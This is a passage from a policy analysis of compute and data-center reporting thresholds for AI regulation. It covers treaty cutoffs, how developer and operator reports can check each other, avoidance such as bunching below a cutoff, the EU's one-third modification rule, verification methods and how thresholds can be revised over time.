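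Even a well-defined speed is only a rough guide to what a cluster can train. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note that memory and the connections between chips can limit a cluster's performance. They would leave these factors to later investigation because including them would make a cutoff too complicated.

### Cutoffs in proposed treaties

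Researchers have also proposed cutoffs for international agreements that would limit AI development. Most of these proposals go beyond reporting and would ban training above a certain level. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with specific numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

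| Proposal | Training compute: ban | Training compute: licence or monitoring | Cluster speed: ban | Cluster speed: licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |

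The speed cutoffs range from 16 H100s, which draw about 23 kW, to 10^20 FLOP/s, which takes 147 MW of H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues want to supervise almost every cluster of AI chips. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach their monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice a forbidden run on a small cluster. The draft also covers clusters with more memory than 16 H100s, so an owner can't avoid supervision by using slower chips with a lot of memory.

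At 40 percent utilization, a cluster running at Aguirre's lower speed limit would take about 290 days to train a model that reaches his licensing level, and a cluster at his upper limit would take the same time to reach the ban. Miotti and colleagues set their speed limits lower, so a cluster at either limit would need about eight years to reach the matching compute level. This leaves a wide margin for faster number formats, but a licensing limit of 10^17 FLOP/s would apply to a cluster of about 100 H100s, which many universities and ordinary companies could own.

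These low numbers make sense for a ban, because a single secret violation could defeat its purpose. They would be hard to justify for a national reporting law, because the government would gain little from a report on every cluster of 17 chips. A low cutoff is also hard to enforce by looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data center above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. They expect chip tracking to work at much lower cutoffs, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

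### How the two reports check each other

Most duties need only one of the two thresholds, but a government needs both to discover unreported training runs. It also needs both to ask how well a model is protected from theft during training, since the developer controls the software and the data center's operator controls physical access.

The two duties should apply independently, so that crossing either threshold triggers a report. The developer's report should name the sites it used, the dates, the number of chips and the number format. The operator's report should list its AI chips and its largest tenants. Officials can then check whether the reported training was physically possible.

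Suppose that a developer says it used all 4,800 GB200s at a 10 MW site for 60 days, in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed they could have performed

4,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU cutoff, that works out to only 13 percent utilization. This is less than the usual 20 to 60 percent, so officials should ask why. The cluster might have broken down often or done other work, or the developer might have left something out of its report. If the developer reports 10^26 FLOP, that is more than the chips could have done, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

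Metered electricity provides another check. If the equipment drew its full 10 MW throughout, training a 10^25 FLOP model on GB200s in 24 days would take about 5,800 megawatt-hours. An operator whose computers used only 1,000 megawatt-hours that year can't have hosted such a run. High consumption is much weaker evidence of one, because the same chips also use electricity when they answer users' questions.

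The operator's report is most useful when no developer mentions the site. If officials learn of 5,000 GB200s on one network that no developer has listed in a model report, they can ask who is using the chips. Often the chips will be serving customers or running experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests going further, with anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers and perhaps inspections to confirm the reports.

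Outsiders can help check the operator's figures. Epoch AI estimates a site's IT load from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then compares the result with permits and company statements. About 80 percent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to cast serious doubt on a reported load of 9 MW if the site actually runs at 30 MW, but not if it runs at 12 MW.

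The reports also have to arrive at about the same time. In the EU, a developer's notice of a run in January 2027 could arrive about 16 months before the data center's report for that year. The Commerce Department's proposal would have avoided this delay because notices about clusters and training runs would have gone to the same office on the same quarterly dates. A government with an annual data center survey could get much the same benefit by requiring operators to report any large new group of AI chips within a few weeks of installing it.

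## Preventing avoidance

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it takes on many duties, including setting up a works council with its own budget, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with its staff. French tax records show far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. Economists call this clustering just below a cutoff "bunching", and it suggests that companies adjust either their size or the size they report.

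### French firms at 50 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured this bunching with tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, mainly about 200,000 manufacturers. To detect bunching, researchers need to know how many firms of each size there would be without the cutoff. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with *n* employees is proportional to n^(−β). If β is 1.8 (an assumed value), the number of firms with 50 employees, divided by the number with 49, should be

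(50 ÷ 49)^(−1.8) ≈ 0.96

or a drop of about 4 percent. The real drop was much sharper. There was also a bulge that started at around 46 employees, a gap just above 50, and a lasting shortage of larger firms. American firms show no such bulge.

How a threshold distorts firm sizes depends on whether the burden it imposes grows with the firm. A fixed burden, such as the time it takes to fill in a form, produces only a bulge of firms just below the cutoff and a gap just above it, because only firms slightly above the cutoff would gain by shrinking. A burden that grows with each worker also reduces the number of larger firms. Garicano and colleagues concluded that the French duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

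Those estimates assume that firms really stayed small. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) checked this by recalculating each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee and are harder to manipulate. The pile-up at 49 employees disappeared when size was measured this way. Near the cutoff, the share of firms that declared fewer employees than were in the records rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent. Firms with 50 employees were suddenly more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on, which brought their declared size to 49.

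False declarations seem to have worked. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared size reached 50, but not when the recalculated size reached 50. The tax office generally doesn't use the number of employees to calculate tax, so it had little reason to check the figure or punish a wrong one.

Garicano and colleagues had also looked at social security data, where the drop at 50 employees was smaller, so some firms may really have stayed small. But their full-time-equivalent figures left out almost a quarter of jobs. Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt the counts to include those jobs, and their explanation, that much of the bunching was false reporting, is more convincing.

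Data center operators have a similar choice between building less and reporting less. Suppose that an operator plans 10.5 MW of IT load and could avoid a 10 MW cutoff by giving up 0.5 MW. That is room for about 345 H100 chips, which at $1.80 an hour would earn up to

345 × $1.80 × 8,760 hours ≈ $5.4 million a year

No sensible company would give that up to avoid the proposed American energy survey, which would cost about $827 to fill in, but it might do so to avoid a license or an expensive audit. For a law that only requires reports, the greater danger is that companies will change only the reported number, by splitting a site between subsidiaries or choosing a favorable definition.

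### Signs of bunching in data centers

The most suggestive evidence of avoidance comes from California. Power plants of 50 to 100 MW can apply there for an exemption from the full licensing process, and the state applies this rule to the backup generators of large data centers. Several projects in Silicon Valley have applied with planned loads of 96 to 99 MW, and a figure like 99 MW is hard to explain except by the limit. But only projects below 100 MW can apply for the exemption, so the applications don't show how many companies would otherwise have built something bigger. Projects above the limit also need a full license, which is a much heavier burden than a report.

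The Dutch evidence is weaker. The Netherlands restricts new data centers that both cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 MW. A cluster of projects just below 70 MW would suggest that developers are avoiding the rule, but there seems to be no published count detailed enough to show one. Developers could also avoid the rule by keeping a site to 10 hectares or less, which data on power alone wouldn't show.

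The EU's data center reports can't settle whether sites bunch below the reporting threshold either. Most sites below 500 kW didn't have to report, so the reports would miss most of any bunching there. Reporting laws generally have this problem because the authority collects data on companies above the cutoff, while bunching happens below it.

To look for bunching just below a threshold, an authority needs a list of sites from another source, such as the electricity utilities. In an invented example with a 10 MW threshold, the list shows about 12 sites in each 1 MW step from 6 to 14 MW, except for 22 between 9 and 10 MW and only two between 10 and 11 MW. The ten extra sites below the threshold match the ten missing above it, so about ten operators probably adjusted the size of their sites or the figures they reported. Officials should then compare this pattern with the years before the law,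 since builders like round numbers anyway.

The sizes on the list also have to be fairly accurate. In a simulation by Garicano and colleagues, raising the typical error in firm size from roughly 15 to 50 percent made the effect of the French cutoff almost impossible to see.

### Closing gaps in a megawatt cutoff

A company could stay below a 10 MW cutoff by putting three neighboring 4 MW halls into separate subsidiaries. Adding up each operator's buildings wouldn't catch this, because each subsidiary would count as a separate operator. The law should treat companies under common control as one operator and add together their buildings on the same or adjoining land. It should also name the company that has to file, such as the parent, or each subsidiary may assume that another has done it. Mark Warner's US Senate bill, which has a 25 MW cutoff, has no rule on affiliates in its reporting half.

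Most reporting laws should add together the IT loads of separate facilities only if the facilities are under common control. Two unrelated firms that each run 6 MW in the same business park are not avoiding the threshold, even if they share a substation.

An operator might build in phases, opening an 8 MW hall in 2027 and a second in 2029. A cutoff based on design capacity would count 16 MW from the start if the second hall already had a building permit or a contract for grid power. It would also count some halls that are never built. Companies should be able to stop reporting such a hall by giving up the permit or the grid capacity, which an operator with real plans to expand would be reluctant to do.

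Operators could also try to drop out of scope temporarily by switching equipment off. French law partly dealt with a similar problem with employee counts by looking back over three years. By 2015, a company needed a works council if it had at least 50 employees in any 12 months of that period, consecutive or not. A data center law could require operators to keep reporting until they have been below the cutoff for two full years.

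**Favorable classification.** Some operators can avoid a duty by changing the category their site falls into. The tax half of Warner's bill, for example, counts a site as an AI data center only if "at least 20 percent" of it "is used for" developing or operating AI, but doesn't specify 20 percent of what. AI servers use a lot of power in a small space, so they might fill 15 percent of a hall's floor and draw 45 percent of its electricity. The hall would then be an AI data center by power but not by floor area. The bill also exempts from the tax provision any building with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a green building rating, whatever its servers are used for.

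The reporting half has a similar weakness. A site that serves both the federal government and other customers is a "dual-use" data center and must report only what the White House budget office prescribes. As worded, one small federal customer could move a 200 MW commercial site into this category. The budget office must keep the two sets of requirements as similar as practicable, but it can add exemptions for national security.

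A test of actual use would close most of these gaps. A law could define a category of data center by the share of IT load that served a given purpose over the past year, and require operators to keep records of that share. For example, a site might count as a government data center only if federal work took up at least 90 percent of its load. Britain could use the same kind of test to limit how much outside business a company's own data center may do and still qualify for the higher 10 MW cutoff.

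Warner's bill requires "any person that operates" a covered site to report. In a leased data hall, the landlord may run the power and cooling while a tenant runs the servers, so each could plausibly argue that the other is the operator. The law should name one of them, usually whoever controls the power supply to the whole site. It should also require tenants to give that company the figures it needs by a fixed date.

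The bill prevents companies from using confidentiality agreements to block disclosures to the authorities. That protects a tenant who wants to give the government information, but it doesn't require the tenant to give the landlord any. This gap matters little for total electricity and water use, which the landlord can measure, but it matters a great deal if the form covers AI chips.

### The cost of broad aggregation

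A broad aggregation rule also affects companies that are not trying to avoid reporting. Suppose a law adds up all of a company's IT load nationwide. A supermarket chain with 30 kW of equipment in each of 400 shops would then have to report a total of 12 MW, even though its server cupboards are irrelevant to finding data centers.

Ownership rules can be too broad in the same way. An investment fund might own 30 percent of each of four unrelated operators with 3 MW each. If the law attributed an operator's full load to anyone owning more than 25 percent of it, the fund would have 12 MW and exceed a 10 MW cutoff, even though it doesn't run any of the sites. The fund would be excluded if the law required control, which usually means more than half of the votes.

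Filling in the extra forms would be fairly cheap. At $827 each, reports from 3,000 harmless companies would cost them about $2.5 million a year. A larger cost could come from the companies that have to work out whether they are covered. The American survey's estimates imply a labor cost of about $95 an hour. If 50,000 companies each spent one hour adding up their server rooms, that would cost

50,000 × $95 = $4.75 million

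or four times the estimated cost of the whole survey. The authority would also have to read 3,000 more reports, on top of the 1,400 it expects.

Leaving small sites out of the sum solves most of this. With a minimum of 500 kW per site, the supermarket chain would know at once that it had nothing to count. A company could still divide 12 MW into 25 sites of 480 kW, but it would have to pay for 25 buildings, grid connections and cooling systems. That risk is reasonable to accept. Most reporting laws could therefore add together only sites above 500 kW that are under common control and on the same or adjoining land. A government that wants to find AI training could also include more distant sites if a single cluster of chips spans them.

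For AI developers, the law should add up training compute for each model and revenue for each corporate group. If a holding company owns two developers that share no code, data or parameters, adding their training compute together would suggest a powerful model that doesn't exist. But their combined revenue shows what the group can afford to spend on compliance.

### Training divided between runs and companies

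A cutoff that applied to each training run separately would miss a large model trained in several short runs. The EU avoids this by adding up the compute from every run that the finished model builds on.

Dividing the work between companies is harder to deal with. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company that has another firm develop a model and then puts the model on the market is responsible for it. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by hiring a contractor for the second half of training. If a group of organizations develops a model together, the coordinator is usually responsible, though the Commission decides case by case.

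The company that trains a model further may also have no connection with the original developer. Many firms download a model and train it on their own data. Treating them all as major AI developers would be excessive, but some may change the model substantially.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider". Under the European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. If the original was above the systemic-risk cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models.

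The Commission uses a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed cutoff would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. According to the Commission's General FAQ, modifiers should become providers only in exceptional cases, and their documentation need only cover what they changed.

The table applies the rule to five invented cases, in which a separate company does the extra training.

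| Original model (FLOP) | Extra training (FLOP) | Share of original | Result for the modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 7% | No provider duties |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Provider of a model with systemic risk, must notify |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 | 42% | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | No provider duties |
| 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 30% | No provider duties |

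The rule works well in the first three cases but leaves a gap in the fourth. The modified model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, yet nobody clearly has to notify the Commission, because the original developer stayed below 10^25 and the modifier used less than a third of the original model's compute. This can happen whenever the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, since adding a third to that amount gives 10^25.

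The last case is more serious because the modifier uses 30 times the compute that would trigger a notice for a new model, but the original was so large that the modifier has no provider duties. Few outsiders can get the parameters of a model that size today, and the Commission expects few modifications of any kind to meet the criterion for now. But training a leading model now takes about 10^27 FLOP, and a third of that is more than California's cutoff for an entire model. The one-third criterion, which seemed strict for models of 2025, becomes very permissive as the original models grow.

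Both gaps have a simple remedy. A modifier should have to notify if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, uses more than 10^25 FLOP itself, or raises the total from below 10^25 FLOP to above it. The modifier would need to know roughly how much compute the original model took, which many developers don't publish.

Under the Commission's existing fallback, a modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute compares its own compute with a third of the relevant legal cutoff instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the original model took an undisclosed 10^26 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 5 × 10^24. The modifier becomes a provider under the fallback, though it has used only 5 percent of the original compute. The fallback errs on the side of caution here, and it gives modifiers a reason to ask developers for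 the real figure.

The guidelines' section on modified models doesn't explain how to treat a series of modifications. A company might add 20 percent to a model's training compute one year and another 20 percent the next. The law should add up all the changes that one company and its affiliates make to the same original model, so that the second change is counted together with the first.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the one-third threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. These powers could cover cases like the fourth, but only if officials learn about the modified model.

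### Models trained on another model's outputs

A small model can learn a lot from the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including one trillion generated by a 400-billion-parameter model. By the usual formulas, training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^23, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24. If the stronger model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, much of the smaller model's ability may come from compute that this total excludes.

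The Commission is right to leave the stronger model's training compute out of the sum. Including it would close this gap, but would also cover far too many models. The small model's total would rise almost 200-fold, and so would that of a student project trained on a few thousand outputs. A law could instead require developers to state whether a model above the cutoff produced a substantial share of their training data, and set a lower reporting cutoff for those that say it did.

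The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is public, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That makes sense for data a developer downloads from someone else, but less sense for data it generated and published itself, which it can identify. The law should count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that the developer or an affiliate produced, whether or not the data is public.

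New ways of combining models will keep appearing. Erben and colleagues warn that each precise definition gives developers a reason to design systems that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. It is therefore safer to start with a general rule, such as the Commission's principle of counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and use specific rules as examples.

Tax laws often let officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A reporting law could do the same for arrangements meant to stay below a reporting threshold. But companies would find it hard to predict when such a clause applies, and officials would struggle to prove a company's purpose, so the clause should be a last resort.

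### Checking the reports

Existing compute rules depend almost entirely on what developers declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check reported training compute or find undisclosed runs. The French case shows how badly self-reporting can fail when companies believe nobody checks. It also suggests a solution: comparing declarations with records kept for other purposes.

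Electricity bills are the best such record for a data center. Warner's bill would let federal officials, or a state that chooses to receive the reports itself, ask electricity and water utilities for information about matters operators must disclose. The utility wouldn't need the operator's permission to answer, and the operator couldn't sue it for breaking a confidentiality agreement. These powers are useful, but the bill doesn't penalize a utility that ignores a request.

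It is also unclear whether officials could ask about a site that claims to be at 24 MW, since an operator below the cutoff has nothing to disclose. A law should allow questions about any site above, say, half the cutoff. It could also require a one-page declaration from sites within 20 percent of the cutoff, so that an operator hiding a larger site would have to make a false statement instead of staying silent.

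Meters reveal much less about training. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. Software that also measures network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

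Even 95 percent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 computing jobs are AI training and the software misclassifies 5 percent of the training jobs and 5 percent of the others. It would correctly flag 190 training jobs and wrongly flag 490 others, so only 28 percent of its warnings would be right. An authority could use such warnings to decide where to ask questions, but not to impose fines.

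Cloud companies' billing records are more precise because they already show how many chips of each type a customer rented and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal cutoff, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours, so a provider could alert the authority at 3.5 million, half the total.

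A customer that splits its work among three providers might not trigger any of the warnings. To catch this, providers would have to report smaller totals and the authority would have to add them up. Billing records also don't cover companies that train on their own chips. Erben and colleagues add that the AI Act may not give officials the power to obtain cloud records, so a new law should grant it explicitly.

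Chip sales data can help officials detect unreported machines that are privately owned. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced more than three-quarters of the world's advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only about 15 percent. A government could compare the number of chips delivered to the country with the number operators report. If suppliers delivered 400,000 and operators reported 310,000, the other 90,000 might be in storage, abroad or in unreported data centers. Officials couldn't identify an offender from the gap, but they would know roughly how much they were missing.

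Test results are another way to check declared compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute declared. A developer may have a good explanation, such as a better training method or data from a stronger model, but either would be worth knowing about.

Chips that count their own operations would be more reliable than any of these checks. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that widespread use would take another four years. A reporting law is needed sooner, and for most purposes it doesn't require such strong proof.

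### Penalties and whistleblowers

A company that cares only about money will report if the expected fine is greater than the cost it avoids by staying silent:

fine > cost avoided ÷ chance of detection

If a report costs $827 and officials catch one offender in 20, the fine has to exceed about $16,500 to deter avoidance. If reporting also leads to a $2 million audit, the fine has to exceed $40 million. A smaller fine is enough if officials catch a larger share of offenders, which is another reason to keep the duties light when the authority can't check many reports.

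The daily penalties in Warner's bill could exceed $16,500 on the first day, but the bill penalizes false or misleading reports only if the operator knew the information was wrong. An operator that carelessly reports 26 MW instead of 60 would owe nothing. A modest fine for careless errors would encourage operators to check their figures, as long as they could correct an honest mistake without paying.

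Under the AI Act, a developer gains little time by hiding a model. If the developer fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer. The duties apply from the date the model met the cutoff, even if officials find out later. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Employees often know facts that don't appear in any meter reading or invoice, such as whether their company split a site to avoid a cutoff or how large a model it planned to train. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend protected channels through which staff at developers and cloud companies can report violations. Officials should still look for supporting records, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grievance.

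Warner's bill would give such employees some protection. A confidentiality agreement couldn't stop anyone who signed it from giving the authorities information that the law requires operators to disclose. But the bill doesn't prohibit an operator from firing an employee for doing so. A reporting law should ban retaliation too.

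## Revising thresholds as technology changes

When EU negotiators settled on a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it was about a fifth of the largest known training run, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP, so the cutoff is about a hundredth of the largest runs, and the law covers much more than it did even though nobody decided to expand it.

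### Five trends and their rates

The growth of the largest training runs has the most direct effect on a compute cutoff. Erben and colleagues put it at four- to fivefold a year, but it seems to have slowed since. Going from 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 in about three years is a twentyfold increase, or

20^(1/3) ≈ 2.7 times a year

The 10^27 figure is a round number and could easily be too low. If the largest run now uses 3 × 10^27 FLOP, training compute has grown by a factor of 3.9 a year, close to the older estimate.

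Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a severalfold reduction each year, with wide uncertainty. The uncertainty will be hard to remove because, as Erben and colleagues point out, measuring the effect in the largest models is prohibitively expensive and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

Newer chips also do more computing per watt. By the figures used earlier for a 10 MW site, Nvidia's Rubin does about 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt as the H100, which is about four years older. That is a gain of 37 percent a year, though only 13 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. Speed per chip has risen faster, by about 70 percent a year in 8-bit arithmetic, because a Rubin chip and its share of the other equipment draw 2.5 times as much power as their H100 equivalents. A threshold set in chips would therefore go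 out of date sooner than one set in megawatts.

The largest sites have grown as well. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, and xAI's site in Memphis reached 100,000 in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so the number of chips roughly doubled each year, though two sites are weak evidence of a trend. At 1.45 kW per H100, the Memphis chips had an IT load of about 145 MW.

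The fifth trend, the shift of computing from training models to using them, has the weakest data behind it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumes that the share of computing used for training released models will fall from 40 to 30 percent in 2027. An authority could replace this assumption with a measurement by asking the largest developers for a yearly breakdown of their computing use.

### Why the trends pull in different directions

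Whether a compute cutoff should go up or down depends on what it is for. If a government wants to monitor the most advanced models, the cutoff should rise with the largest runs. Otherwise officials will receive more and more reports about models that are far behind. If the government wants to know about any model with a certain ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the cutoff should fall, because each year developers need less compute to build such a model. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons mentions both pressures on the EU's cutoff, saying that many models are probably above it and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown a company can reach leading abilities with less compute.

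A megawatt cutoff meant to find AI training has the same problem. The largest runs need bigger sites, which is a reason to raise the cutoff, but hardware also does more computing per watt, which is a reason to lower it.

The table shows how much thresholds set for the two aims would diverge over three years. It assumes that each year the compute used in the largest run quadruples, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds, and computing per megawatt rises by 37 percent. Each site size is the IT load of enough Rubin chips to finish the run in 90 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

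| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | One-tenth of the largest run | Compute to match a 10^26 model of 2026 | Site for the largest run | Site to match a 10^26 model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 66 MW | 6.6 MW |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 190 MW | 1.6 MW |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 560 MW | 0.4 MW |
| 2029 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,600 MW | 0.1 MW |

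A government that set its threshold at 10^26 operations in 2026 would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10^27 by 2029 to keep covering training runs within a factor of ten of the largest, or lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering models with the same ability. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700, or about 500 if the largest run grows 2.7 times a year instead of 4.

The last column shows that governments can't use a power cutoff to track a fixed ability for long. By 2029 the site would need about 0.1 MW, less than half of what a rack of today's Rubin chips draws, and no government will want a report on every site that small. Governments can still use a megawatt cutoff to identify the sites where companies could train the largest models, and they could raise the cutoff for that purpose.

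Improvements in chips don't affect a cutoff meant to protect the grid, because a sudden drop in demand does the same damage however much computing the chips were doing. A cutoff for energy statistics also remains useful over time, because as large sites grow, the sites above a fixed number of megawatts account for a larger share of data centers' total energy use.

Erben and colleagues want compute thresholds to follow the largest training runs and cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would lower a threshold only as a last resort, since a lower one would also cover many older models that raise no concern. Their argument depends partly on training compute growing faster than methods improve. That was a reasonable view in 2025, but if the largest runs now grow 2.7 times a year, compute may be growing only about as fast as methods improve. New models would then more often match the leaders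 with less compute than older models used. A law could cover these new models by applying a lower threshold only to models whose training begins after a set date. Erben and colleagues mention this as a complication, but it seems fairly easy to administer.

### Computing at the time of use

A model can often give better answers if it does more computing before it replies, either by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts and choosing the best. The computing that a finished model does is called inference. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's voluntary approach to advanced AI, and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

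Ansari describes three ways in which models now gain ability outside training: extra computing per answer; software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier work and act in a loop; and compression, which lets a capable model run on an ordinary computer. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference when it is used. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, but it would move a model from California's threshold to a tenth of the EU's.

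Erben and colleagues count the computing these techniques use during training but otherwise leave them out of the threshold, because the companies that use a model, rather than its developer, would adopt them. This argument is weak for the largest developers, which run their own models as a service and decide how much computing each answer gets. Brundage and colleagues draw the more useful lesson that tying a rule to one particular use of computing power "can be perilous".

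Adding inference to the training total wouldn't help much. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate one token. (The amounts of text here are invented.)

- A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP.
- A hard task on which many copies of the model generate a billion tokens takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP.
- A popular service that generates a trillion tokens a day takes 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

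The hard task uses a million times as much computing as the short answer, and the model may succeed at things it couldn't otherwise do. Yet the task uses only a fifty-thousandth of 10^25 FLOP, so it would be negligible in a total based on training. The popular service would exceed the EU's cutoff on its own, but mostly because it has many customers. Total inference is therefore a poor measure of what a model can do, though it is a reasonable measure of how widely people use it.

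The computing used for a single task is the more informative figure. A developer could report the most it allows per task in its product and the most it used in its own tests, along with test results at several levels of computing. If scores are still rising steeply at the highest level, officials know that a customer who pays for more computing might get more out of the model. The tests should go well beyond any cap in the product, because customers can get around a cap by splitting a large task into many requests.

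Officials could also try to monitor inference directly. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting it, and finds that 15 are based on technology that a large provider already uses commercially. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms in a random sample. The ratings describe what works when the company running the model cooperates. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a company or agency with a state's resources, and no provider can monitor models that run on private computers.

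Cloud companies are the natural source of information about inference, as they are for training, but inference is harder to track. A training customer is easy to identify and rents chips for weeks, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. Inspecting those requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting a customer's chip-hours. For a reporting law, yearly totals and test results from developers are probably enough.

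### Ways to change the number

Legislators can revise a threshold by passing a new statute, giving officials the power to change it, or writing a rule that adjusts it automatically. They can also keep the threshold as it is and let officials require individual companies below it to report. The speeds and ratings in the table are judgments.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for companies | Exposure to lobbying | Position in December 2026 |
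|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | One to three years | High between statutes | High, mostly in public | How California and New York set their cutoffs |
| EU delegated act | About six months to a year | Fair | Moderate, from companies and national governments | Available for 10^25, apparently unused |
| UK secondary legislation | Months | Fair | Moderate, mostly on one department | Depends on a bill still in Parliament |
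| Yearly recommendations in California | A year or more, because legislators must still act | High | High, in two rounds | First due by January 1, 2027 |
| Automatic indexation | Immediate | Very high | Low once the law passes | In SB 1047 for its dollar cutoffs, vetoed |
| Cutoff relative to the largest run | Immediate | Low, since rivals' models move it | Low, but companies can influence it by what they disclose | Proposed by researchers |
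| Designation of a single company or model | Weeks to months | Low for companies near the line | High in each case | EU power in force, no known use |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 2.7 to 4 times a year, it will grow four to eight times over that period, so a threshold written into a statute is out of date before any company has to comply with it.

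The EU and Britain avoid some of this delay. The European Commission can use a delegated act to change a limited part of a law by itself. The European Parliament or the member states can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. In Britain, ministers could adjust the data center cutoffs through regulations, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. This is quicker than passing a bill, but fewer people examine the reasons for a new number, so the minister should have to publish those reasons.

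In California, the legislature decides whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. This gives legislators an expert opinion, but opponents who fail to change the recommendation can still try to stop the bill that would enact it.

Suppose a law sets a reporting cutoff of 10^26 operations, a tenth of the largest training run, and automatically quadruples it every year. Companies would know the cutoff years ahead, and nobody could lobby for a different one. But if the largest run grew only 2.7 times a year, the cutoff would reach about a third of it within three years. If the largest runs stopped growing, the cutoff would pass them in 20 months and nobody would have to report. A cutoff that rises automatically should therefore expire after two or three years unless officials confirm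 the rate of increase.

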